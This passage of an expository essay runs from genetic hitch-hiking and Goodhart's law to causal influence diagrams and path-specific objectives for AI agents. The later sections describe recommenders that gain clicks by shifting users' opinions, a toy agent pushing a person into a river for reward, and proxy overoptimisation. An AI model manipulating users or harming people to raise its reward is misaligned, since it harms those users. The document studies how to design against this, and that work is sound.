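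Biologists dispute how often hitch-hiking outweighs drift in nature. Maynard Smith and Haigh concluded that it does in populations of a million or more. In a reply to critics, *The hitch-hiking effect*, they acknowledged that this conclusion depends on an assumption about how much selection goes into replacing old variants with favourable new ones. Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, cites evidence that sweeps noticeably reduce diversity in fruit flies. But he doubts that sweeps explain why protein diversity hardly varies with population size, which was the observation behind the original paper. He thinks many of those protein variants are probably not neutral. The dispute is about how large and frequent the jumps are, so it doesn't affect the argument about their average.

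### What recombination changes

Linkage is rarely complete in animals, because recombination, the reshuffling of chromosomes, gradually separates neighbouring genes. A favourable mutation that arose beside allele a can therefore end up beside allele A in some descendants, so that A survives the sweep.

Let K be the fraction of its original frequency that the neutral variant absent from the mutation's first chromosome keeps after the sweep. Under complete linkage, K = 0. If the mutation arises beside a, A falls from 0.3 to 0.3K. If it arises beside A, a falls from 0.7 to 0.7K, which leaves A at 1 − 0.7K. The expected final frequency is

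0.7 × 0.3K + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7K) = 0.3,

whatever the value of K. Maynard Smith and Haigh calculate K for a population of a million and a mutation with an advantage of 1%. It is 0.13 if recombination separates the two genes with probability 0.0001 per generation, and 0.50 if the probability is 0.0005. The frequencies of A that follow from these values are:

| Probability of recombination | A, if the mutation arises beside a (70%) | A, if it arises beside A (30%) | Expected frequency of A | Average diversity (0.42 before) |
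|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.31 |

Recombination makes the jumps smaller without affecting their average. Their size depends on the ratio of the recombination rate to the mutation's advantage, because a stronger advantage leaves less time for recombination before the mutation takes over (Stephan 2019, *Selective Sweeps*). Hitch-hiking therefore has a large effect only on nearby genes. In drug-resistant malaria parasites from Thailand, several markers very close to the resistance gene show no diversity, but diversity recovers further along the chromosome.

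### Why the average stays the same

Drift and a sweep under complete linkage both end with every copy of the neutral gene descending from a single earlier copy. All 2N copies were equally likely to be that ancestor, because whether a copy is A or a doesn't affect its chance of success. If 30% of the copies were A, the ancestor had a 30% chance of being A.

In the simplest kind of symmetric ignorance, someone knows that a variable will change but has no information about the direction, so a rise and a fall of any given size are equally likely. The expected change is then zero, even if every possible change is large. The neutral gene is a slightly different kind, because A's frequency is more likely to fall than to rise. It has a 0.7 chance of falling by 0.3 and a 0.3 chance of rising by 0.7, so the expected change is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

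Not knowing whether a quantity will rise or fall does not guarantee that its expected value stays the same, because the possible rises and falls may differ in size. If the mill is equally likely to fill the 10-metre lake or drain it, the expected depth falls from 8 metres to 5. It stays at 8 only if filling is four times as likely as draining, and there is no reason why a mill should produce those odds. For the neutral gene, the odds that keep the average unchanged follow from the copies being interchangeable.

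The symmetry also fails if the copies differ in some relevant way. Suppose chromosomes with A mutate twice as often as the others, although A itself is harmless. The favourable mutation now arises beside A with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46, so under complete linkage the expected frequency of A rises from 0.3 to 0.46. Even when the symmetry holds, it applies only to predictions made before the mutation appears. Once the mutation begins to spread, anyone who reads the sequence around it can tell whether A will become more or less common.

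### When middling values are best

As with the lake, a wider spread can do harm even if the average is unchanged. Jensen's inequality gives the general rule. If a function f is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards like an arch, then

E[f(Y)] ≤ f(E[Y]).

The average of the values is at most the value at the average Y, and it is strictly lower if Y varies over a range where the graph is curved.

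Suppose a snail keeper wants an even mix of two shell colours, which depend on a neutral gene. He scores his colony as 400p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of variant A. The score is 100 when p = 0.5 and 0 when either variant is lost. A colony with p = 0.3 scores 84. Once drift has fixed one variant, or after a sweep under complete linkage, the expected frequency is still 0.3 but the score is certain to be 0. With a recombination probability of 0.0005, as in the last row of the table, the expected score after the sweep is 63. If the keeper instead wanted as much A as possible and scored the colony as 100p, his expected score would stay at 30. A keeper who wanted a uniform colony of either colour would benefit from the same process.

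A keeper with many separate colonies can undo much of the loss from drift. If he starts 100 colonies with A at a frequency of 0.3 and waits long enough, about 30 will have only A and about 70 only a, and he can restore a frequency close to 0.3 by mixing the animals. If he has a single colony and it loses one variant, only a new mutation or an animal from elsewhere can bring that variant back.

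## Selecting on a flawed score: independent errors and heavy tails

Unlike the colour of a breeder's cows, the variable people care about is often part of what they measure, mixed with error. Suppose a funder wants to support useful projects but can't observe usefulness directly, so it keeps every project that reviewers score above some threshold t. The score is S = V + X, where V is the project's true value and X is the error. With some kinds of error, very strict selection leaves the average of V unchanged, even though V is part of the score.

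This is one version of Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traces the best-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 remark was that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Neither wording specifies how bad the failure is. Stricter selection might bring no further gain, undo earlier gains, or leave the funder worse off than picking projects at random would.

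### A lucky review and a typing error

Suppose half the projects are useful (V = 1) and half are harmful (V = −1), so the average value is 0. Each project's score is its value plus or minus 1, with equal chance, depending on the reviewer's mood. The possible scores are −2, 0 and 2, and only a useful project with a generous reviewer gets a 2. If the funder keeps only the projects that score 2, their average value is 1, up from 0 for all projects.

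Now suppose the reviewers judge every project perfectly, but in 1% of cases someone makes a typing error that adds 100 to the score. Every score above 50 contains a typing error. These errors are as common among harmful projects as among useful ones, so the projects that score above 50 have an average value of 0.

A less ambitious funder would do much better. Keeping all scores above 0 means keeping every useful project and the few harmful ones with typing errors, for an average value of 0.98. (Keeping only scores of 101 would raise the average to 1, but this works only because every typing error has exactly the same size.)

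### Why the tail of the error matters

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. A project passes the threshold if X is greater than t − V, so a useful project needs an error above t − 1 and a harmful one needs an error above t + 1. If the errors are independent of the values, the average value of the projects that pass is

[P(X > t − 1) − P(X > t + 1)] / [P(X > t − 1) + P(X > t + 1)].

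Everything depends on how much harder it is to get an error above t + 1 than one above t − 1. Here are the results for three error distributions:

| Chance of an error above x | Average value, t = 2 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bell curve | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exponential, e⁻ˣ | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Power law, x⁻³ (for x ≥ 1) | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

Under a bell curve, an error above 11 is vastly rarer than one above 9, so almost every project that scores above 10 is useful. With exponential errors, the ratio between the two chances is the same at every threshold, so stricter selection stops helping. The power law is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. An error above 101 is nearly as likely as one above 99, so a project's value hardly affects whether it scores above 100. But the average value approaches 0 slowly as the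 threshold rises. A threshold of 10 keeps about one project in 940, and a threshold of 100 keeps about one in a million.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, state a general result for independent errors. Roughly, if the error's tail is heavier than an exponential's, and heavier than the value's tail by slightly more than a factor of t, then

E[V | S ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

A project of value v passes with probability P(X > t − v). When the error is heavy-tailed and t is large, this is almost equal to P(X > t) for any fixed v. Projects of all ordinary values then pass at nearly the same rate, so those that pass have nearly the same mix of values as the original pool. In the limit, V is unchanged in distribution as well as in expectation. The condition on the value's tail ensures that projects of enormous true value are too rare to affect the average.

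If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential's, the average value instead rises to the maximum possible value, or without limit if there is no maximum. If the value V has the sufficiently heavier tail, it swaps roles with the error X in the theorem, so the average error returns to its baseline.

Thomas and Kwa explain the difference by considering the most likely way to get a very high score. Under a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the draws that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. Because probability falls so quickly, the best scorers usually combine a fairly high value with a fairly high error. With heavy tails, either the value or the error can more easily supply nearly the whole score, and the one with the heavier tail usually does.

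Selecting on a score with independent errors can't lower the average value below its baseline, whatever the threshold. For a given error x, a project passes if V is greater than t − x, so selection discards only the lowest values, which can't reduce the average.

### When to stop, and what the baseline is worth

Strict selection can give a worse average than milder selection long before the average falls back to its level without selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study values spread evenly between 0 and 1 with power-law errors. As the threshold rises, the average value first increases, then falls sharply, and finally returns to its level without selection.

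They suggest that for errors like these, it can be counterproductive to keep less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between value and score in the whole pool. That means keeping at least 49% of them with a correlation of 0.9, and at least 14% with 0.99. The funder would need a correlation of 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely.

This rule doesn't carry over to other distributions. In another of their calculations, both value and error follow power laws, and the error has the heavier tail. The rule would put the danger point at about one option in 256, but top scores and values become negatively correlated only at about one in four million. A theorem about the limit may therefore matter little to a funder with 500 applications.

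A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post objected to the word "catastrophic", because a result no better than the average without optimisation is only "where we started from". One of the two replied that the name echoes catastrophic forgetting, in which a machine-learning model loses one skill while learning another, and that the average of the pool may itself be very bad. In one of the post's examples, someone draws random strings of 10,000 bits and keeps those that people rate highly as research proposals. The average string is gibberish, so if the selected strings are no better than average, they are gibberish too, despite their high ratings. A funder with a pool of decent projects would lose only the benefit of choosing between them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that a common safeguard in AI training, penalising a model's KL divergence (a measure of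 how far its behaviour has moved from where it started), does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors.

### Errors that depend on the value

Without independence, the average value can go in either direction. The simplest case is a joint bell curve for value and score, where

E[V | S ≥ t] − E[V] = [Cov(V, S) / Var(S)] × (E[S | S ≥ t] − E[S]).

The change in the average value is proportional to the covariance of value and score, just as a breeder's correlated response is proportional to a genetic covariance. Since S = V + X, that covariance equals Var(V) + Cov(V, X). It is positive when the errors are independent, because Cov(V, X) is then zero. The average value stays at its baseline only if Cov(V, X) = −Var(V), as would happen if reviewers marked good projects down by exactly as much as they were better. If reviewers marked them down by more, selection would lower the average value,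 and would lower it further as the threshold rose.

When value and score do not follow a bell curve, selecting high scores can lower the average value even if the covariance of value and score is positive. Suppose again that the funder's reviewers are accurate, but that typing errors now affect only harmful projects, adding 100 to 1% of their scores and subtracting 100 from another 1%. The average error is zero for both useful and harmful projects, and the covariance of value and score is 1. Yet every project that scores above 50 is harmful, so keeping only those projects lowers the average value from 0 to −1, the lowest possible.

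The same thing can happen at every high threshold if the error's tail is heavier for worse projects. Let V follow an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. For a project of value v, let the chance of an error above x be x^−(3+v), so that worthless projects have the most extreme errors. The chance that a project of value v passes a high threshold t is then roughly t^−(3+v), or t⁻³ × e^(−v ln t). Multiplying this by the original density, e⁻ᵛ, shows that the values of the projects that pass also follow an exponential distribution, with an average of about 1/(1 + ln t). This average is 0.18 at a threshold of 100 and 0.07 at a million, and it approaches 0, the lowest possible value, as the threshold rises. Subtracting each project's average error from its score would make the scores right on average at every value, but the limit would still be 0.

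El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average value of the selected options can fall without limit as the threshold rises. In their construction, value has an average of −1 and no minimum. The error has an average of zero and the same variance at every value. Only the thickness of its tail varies, and the tail is thickest for the worst options.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee success either. A comment on Thomas and Kwa's post describes values that follow a standard bell curve, with bell-curve errors of standard deviation 2 for values between −1 and 1 and no errors for other values. If every option had such errors, the average value would rise without limit as selection became stricter. Removing the errors from the best options makes their scores more accurate but stops this rise. The average then approaches 1, not 0 as the comment says, because the highest scores come from options with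 large errors and values just below 1.

As the threshold rises, four outcomes are possible:

| Goodhart effect | Correlation of value and score among top scorers | Average value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum | Both follow power laws, and the value has the heavier tail |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum | Value and error follow independent bell curves |
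| Weak | May take any sign | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Values of ±1 with exponential or power-law errors |
| Strong | May take any sign | Falls to its minimum | Exponential values whose errors have heavier tails for worse options |

If the value has no maximum, "rises to its maximum" means that the average grows without limit. In the benign case, a score can stop ranking the best options reliably and still be worth maximising. The weak category is too broad to determine whether a variable stays at its baseline, because it includes both the exponential errors that hold the average at 0.76 and the power-law errors that return it to 0.

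Writers also use these words differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect strong if value and score are negatively correlated among the top scorers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which applies these ideas to training AI models, also requires that further optimisation lowers the expected value. The x⁻³ errors in the earlier table meet both definitions. Among projects that pass the threshold of 100, the harmful ones average 150.5 points and the useful ones 149.5, because a harmful project needs a larger error to pass, and power-law errors exceed a higher minimum by more on average. But the average value of the projects that pass is still slightly above its baseline.

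### How realistic is independence?

Any score can be written as the value plus an error, where the error is defined as the score minus the value. The assumption that this error is independent of the value is stronger than it looks. It makes the covariance of value and score equal to the variance of the value, so the score must contain some information about what people want. A score unrelated to the value, such as a lottery number, violates the assumption, because its error is the lottery number minus the value, which tends to be lower for better options.

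Independence is plausible when the error has a separate source, such as typing mistakes or electrical noise in an instrument. It is less plausible when a score leaves out part of what people care about. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Neth calls such scores subset proxies and distinguishes them from correlated proxies, which measure something else that tends to accompany the value. If the value is happiness plus beauty and the score measures only happiness, the error is the negative of beauty, which is part of the value. Selecting for happiness then leaves average beauty unchanged only if average beauty is the same at every level of happiness.

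Another commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post argues that proxies usually fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar circumstances. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans. A reviewer who judges ordinary research proposals well may misjudge one designed to manipulate its reader. In both cases, the largest errors occur in a particular kind of option, so the average value of the top-scoring options depends on how good that kind is.

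El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a case of this sort. A program recommends content to a user, whose stated tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The measure used to choose among candidate programs underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidates, the correlation between measured and true performance is 0.8. The candidate that does best on the measure scores 61,099 on it but only 986 on the true goal, where the best candidate scores 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems. They also say that their theorems probably don't apply to deployed algorithms, because the goal and the error are unlikely to be independent.

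Thomas and Kwa also call independence a strong assumption, along with the assumption that optimisation works like picking high scorers from a pool. One of them expects similar results to hold under much weaker versions of independence. That may be true for some classes of errors, but the examples with dependent errors show that neither accuracy on average nor light tails is enough. The theorem shows that selection can fail even when the errors are independent of the value. It gives no reason to expect selection to leave the value unchanged when the errors depend on it.

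### Optimising a proxy because the errors could go either way

One argument for maximising a flawed score makes no reference to tails. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that knows its proxy S but not the true objective, S + W. If every possible W is as likely as its opposite, −W, the unknown part averages to zero for every plan. The plan with the highest score then has the highest expected value, so the agent should maximise the proxy.

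The symmetry has to hold after the agent knows the scores, and symmetric errors don't guarantee that. In the example with moody reviewers, errors of 1 and −1 were equally common in the pool, but every project with a score of 2 had an error of 1. A high score is usually evidence of a positive error. When value and error follow independent bell curves with means of zero and equal variance, a project's expected value is half its score. The funder should still choose the project with the highest score, but should expect a high-scoring project to be worth less than its score. With heavy-tailed errors, a higher score can mean a lower expected value, so choosing the highest score can be a mistake.

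Armstrong himself rejects the symmetry for a different reason. Suppose a factory's true objective is to make nails and its proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent that maximises the proxy would turn the world's metal into straight pieces, few of them nails. The mirror-image objective, with −W in place of W, is twice the number of straight pieces minus the number of nails. Maximising the proxy would serve that objective very well, but hardly anyone would have such an objective. People who speak of Goodhart's law normally assume that their true objective is like the nail-making one.

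Armstrong then asks what the agent should do if it knows only that maximising the proxy is worse than some default plan. That knowledge rules out every W that would make the proxy-maximising plan better than the default. The remaining possibilities no longer average to zero, so the agent stops maximising the proxy blindly. He concludes that even this little knowledge greatly reduces the damage.

A reply to the post argues that one such fact excludes very little. Suppose the default plan has a score and a true value of 0, while the top plan has a score of 10 and a true value equally likely to be 30 or −10. The agent expects the top plan to be worth 10. If it then learns that this plan is worse than the default, it knows the plan is worth −10 and rejects it. But a very different plan may have a score of 9.9 and an equally uncertain, unrelated error. The agent still expects that plan to be worth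 9.9, so it chooses it. To rule out such plans, the agent would have to know how errors in different plans are related.

Another reply shows that knowing about Goodhart's law doesn't tell anyone when to stop optimising a proxy. Let the true value be x + 2y and the proxy be x, starting from x = 2 and y = 10, where the true value is 22. Raising x to 10 brings the true value to 30. If limited resources keep x + y from exceeding 20, raising x to 20 forces y down to 0 and the true value to 20, below where it started. With unlimited resources, raising x would always increase the true value, but if the resources had been fully in use at the start, any increase in x would have lowered it.

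The dispute over mirror-image objectives continued in the comments on a later post, *The reverse Goodhart problem*. One commenter calls such an objective cheating because its definition uses the proxy, whereas people need a proxy because they can't measure their true goal. The reply is that the definitions are symmetric, since one can equally well define the original objective from the proxy and its mirror image. The algebra is correct, but this symmetry doesn't make the two objectives equally probable, as Armstrong's argument requires.

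*Constructing Goodhart*, another forum post, gives a more concrete reason why the errors may not be symmetric. Suppose a nail factory maximises the number of nails by using smaller moulds. If the size of its current mould were random, the mould would be as likely to be too big as too small, so a smaller one might improve the nails. But a working factory has usually already made the changes that increase the number of nails without making them worse. The remaining changes involve trade-offs, so pushing for more nails will make them smaller or weaker. The factory may still gain at first if its managers were perfectionists who made too few nails.

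## Acting on a variable instead of selecting on it: causal diagrams of an agent's influence

Breeders and funders choose among animals or projects without altering them. Many optimisers also act on the world, and the associations that predict the results of selection may not predict the results of acting. Suppose rain averages 1 mm on the half of days with high air pressure and 5 mm on the other half, which have low pressure, so the average for all days is 3 mm. Someone who picks the days when an accurate barometer reads high gets an average of 1 mm. Someone who forces the needle up every day always gets a high reading, but the rain still averages 3 mm.

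Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, express this difference with a causal model, which gives each variable a function that sets its value from its direct causes and some random influences. The intervention do(X = x), in Judea Pearl's notation, replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves all the other functions alone. Forcing the needle up replaces the function that links the needle to the pressure. The function for rain depends on the pressure but not on the needle, so the rain doesn't change:

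E[rain | needle high] = 1 mm, but E[rain | do(needle high)] = 3 mm.

Conversely, two variables can be unrelated in the records even though acting on one changes the other. Suppose rain alone would leave the mill's lake at 7 metres in dry years and 9 metres in wet ones, and each unit of output lowers it by a metre. A manager has always produced 1 unit in dry years and 3 in wet years, so the lake has ended every year at 6 metres. Selecting the years of high output gives the same depth as selecting the others, because the manager produced more only when extra rain offset the effect. A new manager concludes from the records that output doesn't affect the lake and produces 5 units every year. The depth falls to 2 metres in dry years and 4 in wet ones, for an average of 3.

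Effects can also cancel within the mechanism. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, point out that a cause can be statistically independent of its effect if it works through pathways that offset each other. Suppose the mill has a pump that replaces the water it uses, up to 3 units a year. Raising output from 1 to 3 then has no effect on the lake, so two years with the same rainfall end at the same depth even if their output differs within that range. At 5 units, the pump can't keep up and the lake loses 2 metres. The pump's capacity had no effect on the lake at lower output, and the energy supply of dairy cows may have been a similar limit before yields rose.

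### Does the Price equation identify causes?

Biologists usually read the two terms of the Price equation as the effects of selection and transmission. Okasha and Otsuka argue that this reading needs causal assumptions that the equation doesn't contain. One reason is that association does not imply causation. A neutral gene that sits beside a favourable mutation covaries positively with fitness without affecting it. Similarly, a herd of fast deer may do better than a herd of slow deer only because fast individuals survive more often, even if belonging to a fast herd helps no one.

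Their other reason applies even if "selection" means only an association with fitness. Suppose two animals have horns of 2 cm and 4 cm. The first leaves half the average number of offspring, and the second leaves one and a half times the average. The first animal's offspring have horns the same length as their parent's, but the second's have horns 1 cm shorter than their parent's. Mean horn length falls from 3 cm to 2.75 cm. In the Price equation, the covariance term is +0.5 and the transmission term is −0.75.

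To measure selection's effect, Okasha and Otsuka ask what would have happened if all the animals had been equally fit and everything else had stayed the same. The mean would have fallen to 2.5 cm, so selection raised it by 0.25 cm, only half the covariance term. Without the change in transmission, the mean would have risen to 3.5 cm, so transmission lowered it by 0.75 cm. These two effects sum to −0.5 cm, but the actual change was −0.25 cm, because the fitter animal also had the larger loss in transmission.

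Even this calculation assumes that equalising fitness would not change the animals' horns or the differences between parents and offspring. Okasha and Otsuka describe a gene for which this assumption fails. It makes animals more fertile but also leads them to wander into a region with high radiation, which lowers their survival and causes more mutations in their offspring. The wandering affects both fitness and transmission, so the terms of the equation no longer measure distinct causes.

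Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, starts from the algebra. If a quantity is a product bx, and b′ and x′ are the new values of its factors, then

Δ(bx) = bΔx + x′Δb.

The Price equation applies this rule to an average, with the animals' shares of the population as one factor and their trait values as the other. An equally valid version is b′Δx + xΔb. In the horn example, the first version gives 0.5 − 0.75 and the second gives 0.25 − 0.5. Both equal −0.25, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer either. The first evaluates selection using the parents' horns, and the second uses their offspring's.

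According to Frank, the coefficients take on causal meaning when someone treats them as effects and chooses what to hold fixed. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher wanted to isolate the direct effect of selection on average fitness, so he let the gene frequencies change but held each gene's average effect on fitness constant. The resulting partial change equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Others, including Price, rejected this as a definition of what selection does, because a gene's average effect usually depends on the gene frequencies, which selection changes. Economists use the same algebra to divide a wage gap between two groups into a part due to differences in education, say, and a part due to differences in how employers reward education. They often care more about the second part because it may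 reflect discrimination.

Frank, like Okasha and Otsuka, accepts that the equation alone doesn't establish causes. But he considers formal causal models an elaborate way to reach an insight that follows simply from the chain rule, and he thinks the choice of causal interpretation is partly subjective. Okasha and Otsuka want an explicit model that others can test. The example of the gene that leads animals into radiation supports their view. People may choose which "what if" question to ask, but the answer depends on what else would change, which can't be worked out from the product rule. If a breeder finds zero covariance between fitness and coat colour in one generation, selection left the average colour unchanged that time, but the average could change if the breeder chose or treated the animals differently.

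### Variables downstream of a decision

A variable is downstream of a decision if a chain of cause and effect leads from the decision to it. If there is no such chain, the variable takes exactly the same value whichever option the agent chooses, though it may still change over time for other reasons. This is a stronger guarantee than an unchanged average. A downstream variable can also keep the same average, but only if the decision's effects on it happen to be absent or to cancel out, as they did while the pump kept up.

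A causal influence diagram shows these chains as arrows between variables, with no loops. It marks one or more variables as decisions and others as utilities, and the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of the utilities. An arrow into a decision represents information that the agent has when choosing. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance and, partly through attendance, the students' test results. Illness and the number of graduate students in the class also affect attendance, but the decision doesn't affect either of them.

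The lecturer may take into account how many graduate students there are. If lecturers put lectures online mainly for classes with many graduate students, the records will show more of these students in classes with online lectures. Putting another lecture online still won't add any, just as moving the needle doesn't stop the rain. The diagram makes the distinction clear if its arrows are right. The new mill manager would have drawn no arrow from output to the lake, and the diagram would have wrongly shown that output had no effect on it.

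### A test for instrumental incentives

An agent can influence many things that make no difference to its objective. To pick out the variables that an agent has a reason to influence, Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive*. Let U be the agent's utility under its actual decision. Let U_{X_d} be the utility if the variable X responded as though the agent had made some other decision d, while everything else responded to the actual decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, there is some d for which

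E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both averages take account of what the agent knows when it decides. In other words, the decision's influence on X matters to the agent's success, apart from anything else the decision does. An earlier definition required only that the agent would benefit from controlling X. By that standard, as Carey and colleagues note, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no means of doing so.

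The graphical test is simple. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path

decision → … → X → … → utility.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if no such path exists, the incentive is absent whatever the numbers in the model are. If there is a path, an incentive is possible, but the diagram alone can't show whether the incentive is present or how strong it is.

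Their main example of such a path is a recommender that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. It bases its choices on a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's later opinions, which in turn affect clicks. Opinions don't enter the objective, which counts only clicks, but they lie on the path

posts shown → influenced opinions → clicks.

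The recommender may therefore have a reason to change them. For instance, a more emotional user's clicks might be easier to predict. The original opinions also affect clicks, but they pass the test because the recommender's decision comes too late to influence them.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. The influenced opinions then no longer affect the utility. This works only if the model hasn't learned the effects of earlier posts on opinion, so they suggest training it to predict clicks on each post when it is offered by itself.

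A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a critique of this approach, illustrates its benefit with a sequence of five posts, each linking to the next. The user leaves at the first link they don't click. They click on each link to a cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them love pandas and click on every later one. Five cat posts yield 0.97 clicks on average (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ...), and five panda posts yield 0.4 × 5 = 2. A recommender that maximises actual clicks shows the pandas. The redesigned recommender treats the user's interest in pandas as fixed at 0.4, so it predicts 0.66 clicks for the panda posts and shows the cats.

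### Influence without an incentive

The redesign works in this example only because the user initially prefers cats. If the probability of clicking on a first panda post were 0.6, the redesigned recommender would predict 1.38 clicks for the panda posts and choose them. The user would still become a panda lover, although this change would add nothing to the recommender's utility. Removing the path to the utility removes the incentive to change opinions in a particular direction, but the diagram still has an arrow from the posts to the influenced opinions, so the recommender can still change them by accident. The commenter also points out that if every available post changes opinions, no method of choosing posts can prevent a change.

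Such accidents can be systematic. Armstrong and Gorman describe a mobile game that chooses an opponent for each new player. The player knows that the longsword and a much flashier sword are equally good, but losing to someone with the flashy sword convinces the player that it is worth a higher price. Suppose the longsword costs $5, the flashy one costs $20, and a new player always buys a sword after losing. A system that maximises sales will choose opponents with the flashy sword. A redesigned system predicts purchases from the player's original opinion that the swords are equally good. Its predicted revenue is $5 for either match, so choosing an opponent with the flashy sword doesn't increase it.

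But suppose opponents with flashy swords also teach new players more about the game, so that 60% of players buy a sword after meeting them and 50% after meeting the others. Going by the original opinions, the two matches are worth $3 and $2.50. The redesigned system will always choose the flashy opponent, as the manipulative system would, and every new player will end up overvaluing the flashy sword. Armstrong and Gorman warn that when an unprotected variable carries information about the protected one, an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the protected variable on purpose.

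Everitt and colleagues agreed in a reply that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced. They had added "instrumental" to the name to separate influence that serves the agent's objective from influence that is a side effect. The test therefore doesn't show whether a variable will keep its baseline value. If the variable is on no path to the objective, the agent won't change it to serve that objective, but may still change it as a side effect. The decision can't affect the variable at all if no path leads from the decision to it.

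### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the redesigned recommender. They consider variables that they call delicate, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for them and easy to do harm by influencing them deliberately. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The agent scores each possible action a as if the delicate variable Z took the value it would have had under some default action ā, while everything else responded to a. Its objective is then

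U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a).

This cuts the paths from the action through Z to the utility. The default could be the behaviour of a trusted policy, a rule for how Z tends to change by itself, or the value of Z at the start. Farquhar and colleagues consider the trusted policy the most principled choice, but it requires a simulation good enough to work out what would have happened under that policy.

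In the simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and collects 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person therefore gains it nothing, so it takes the long path.

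The new objective doesn't require the agent to keep the person where they are. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the short path. They regard this as an advantage, since the agent can adapt to changes it didn't seek. But the objective also gives the agent no reason to prevent such changes.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already face influences in many directions. But if the posts that interest a user most are also the ones that would radicalise them, a recommender could radicalise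 the user without any incentive to change their beliefs. An example of harm like this can show that a variable is unstable, but there is no comparable way to prove that it is stable.

Someone also has to draw the right diagram, decide which variables are delicate (partly a moral question), and observe those variables at least partly. Beyond a single time step, experiments generally can't measure the effects used in the objective, because those effects involve one variable responding to the default action while the others respond to a different one, and no actual trial has this form. A designer must rely on a simulation or on extra assumptions.

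Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender adapted from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked visited more often, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. Across 100 runs, each of three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it, and none noticeably reduced the accuracy of the recommendations. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it shows people the same topics repeatedly. The simulated preferences were unstable by design, so the remaining drift isn't evidence about real users, but it does confirm that an agent can keep changing a variable after losing the incentive to do so.

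### An experiment on shifting preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured how far different recommenders moved the preferences of simulated users. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle and started near 130°. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, which made them easier to satisfy. A recommender could therefore gain engagement by moving their preferences towards one of these points.

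The experiment compared a myopic recommender, which maximised only immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to maximise engagement over the long term. Carroll and colleagues scored the items that users chose in three ways: by the users' current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a random recommender. The last was a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They also trained versions of both recommenders whose objective was the sum of all three scores, which penalised them for shifting preferences away from either baseline. The averages over 1,000 simulated users were:

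| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, planning ahead raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but users ended up choosing items that had almost no value by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, though less strongly. Because it optimised only for immediate engagement, this shift was a side effect of satisfying their current preferences.

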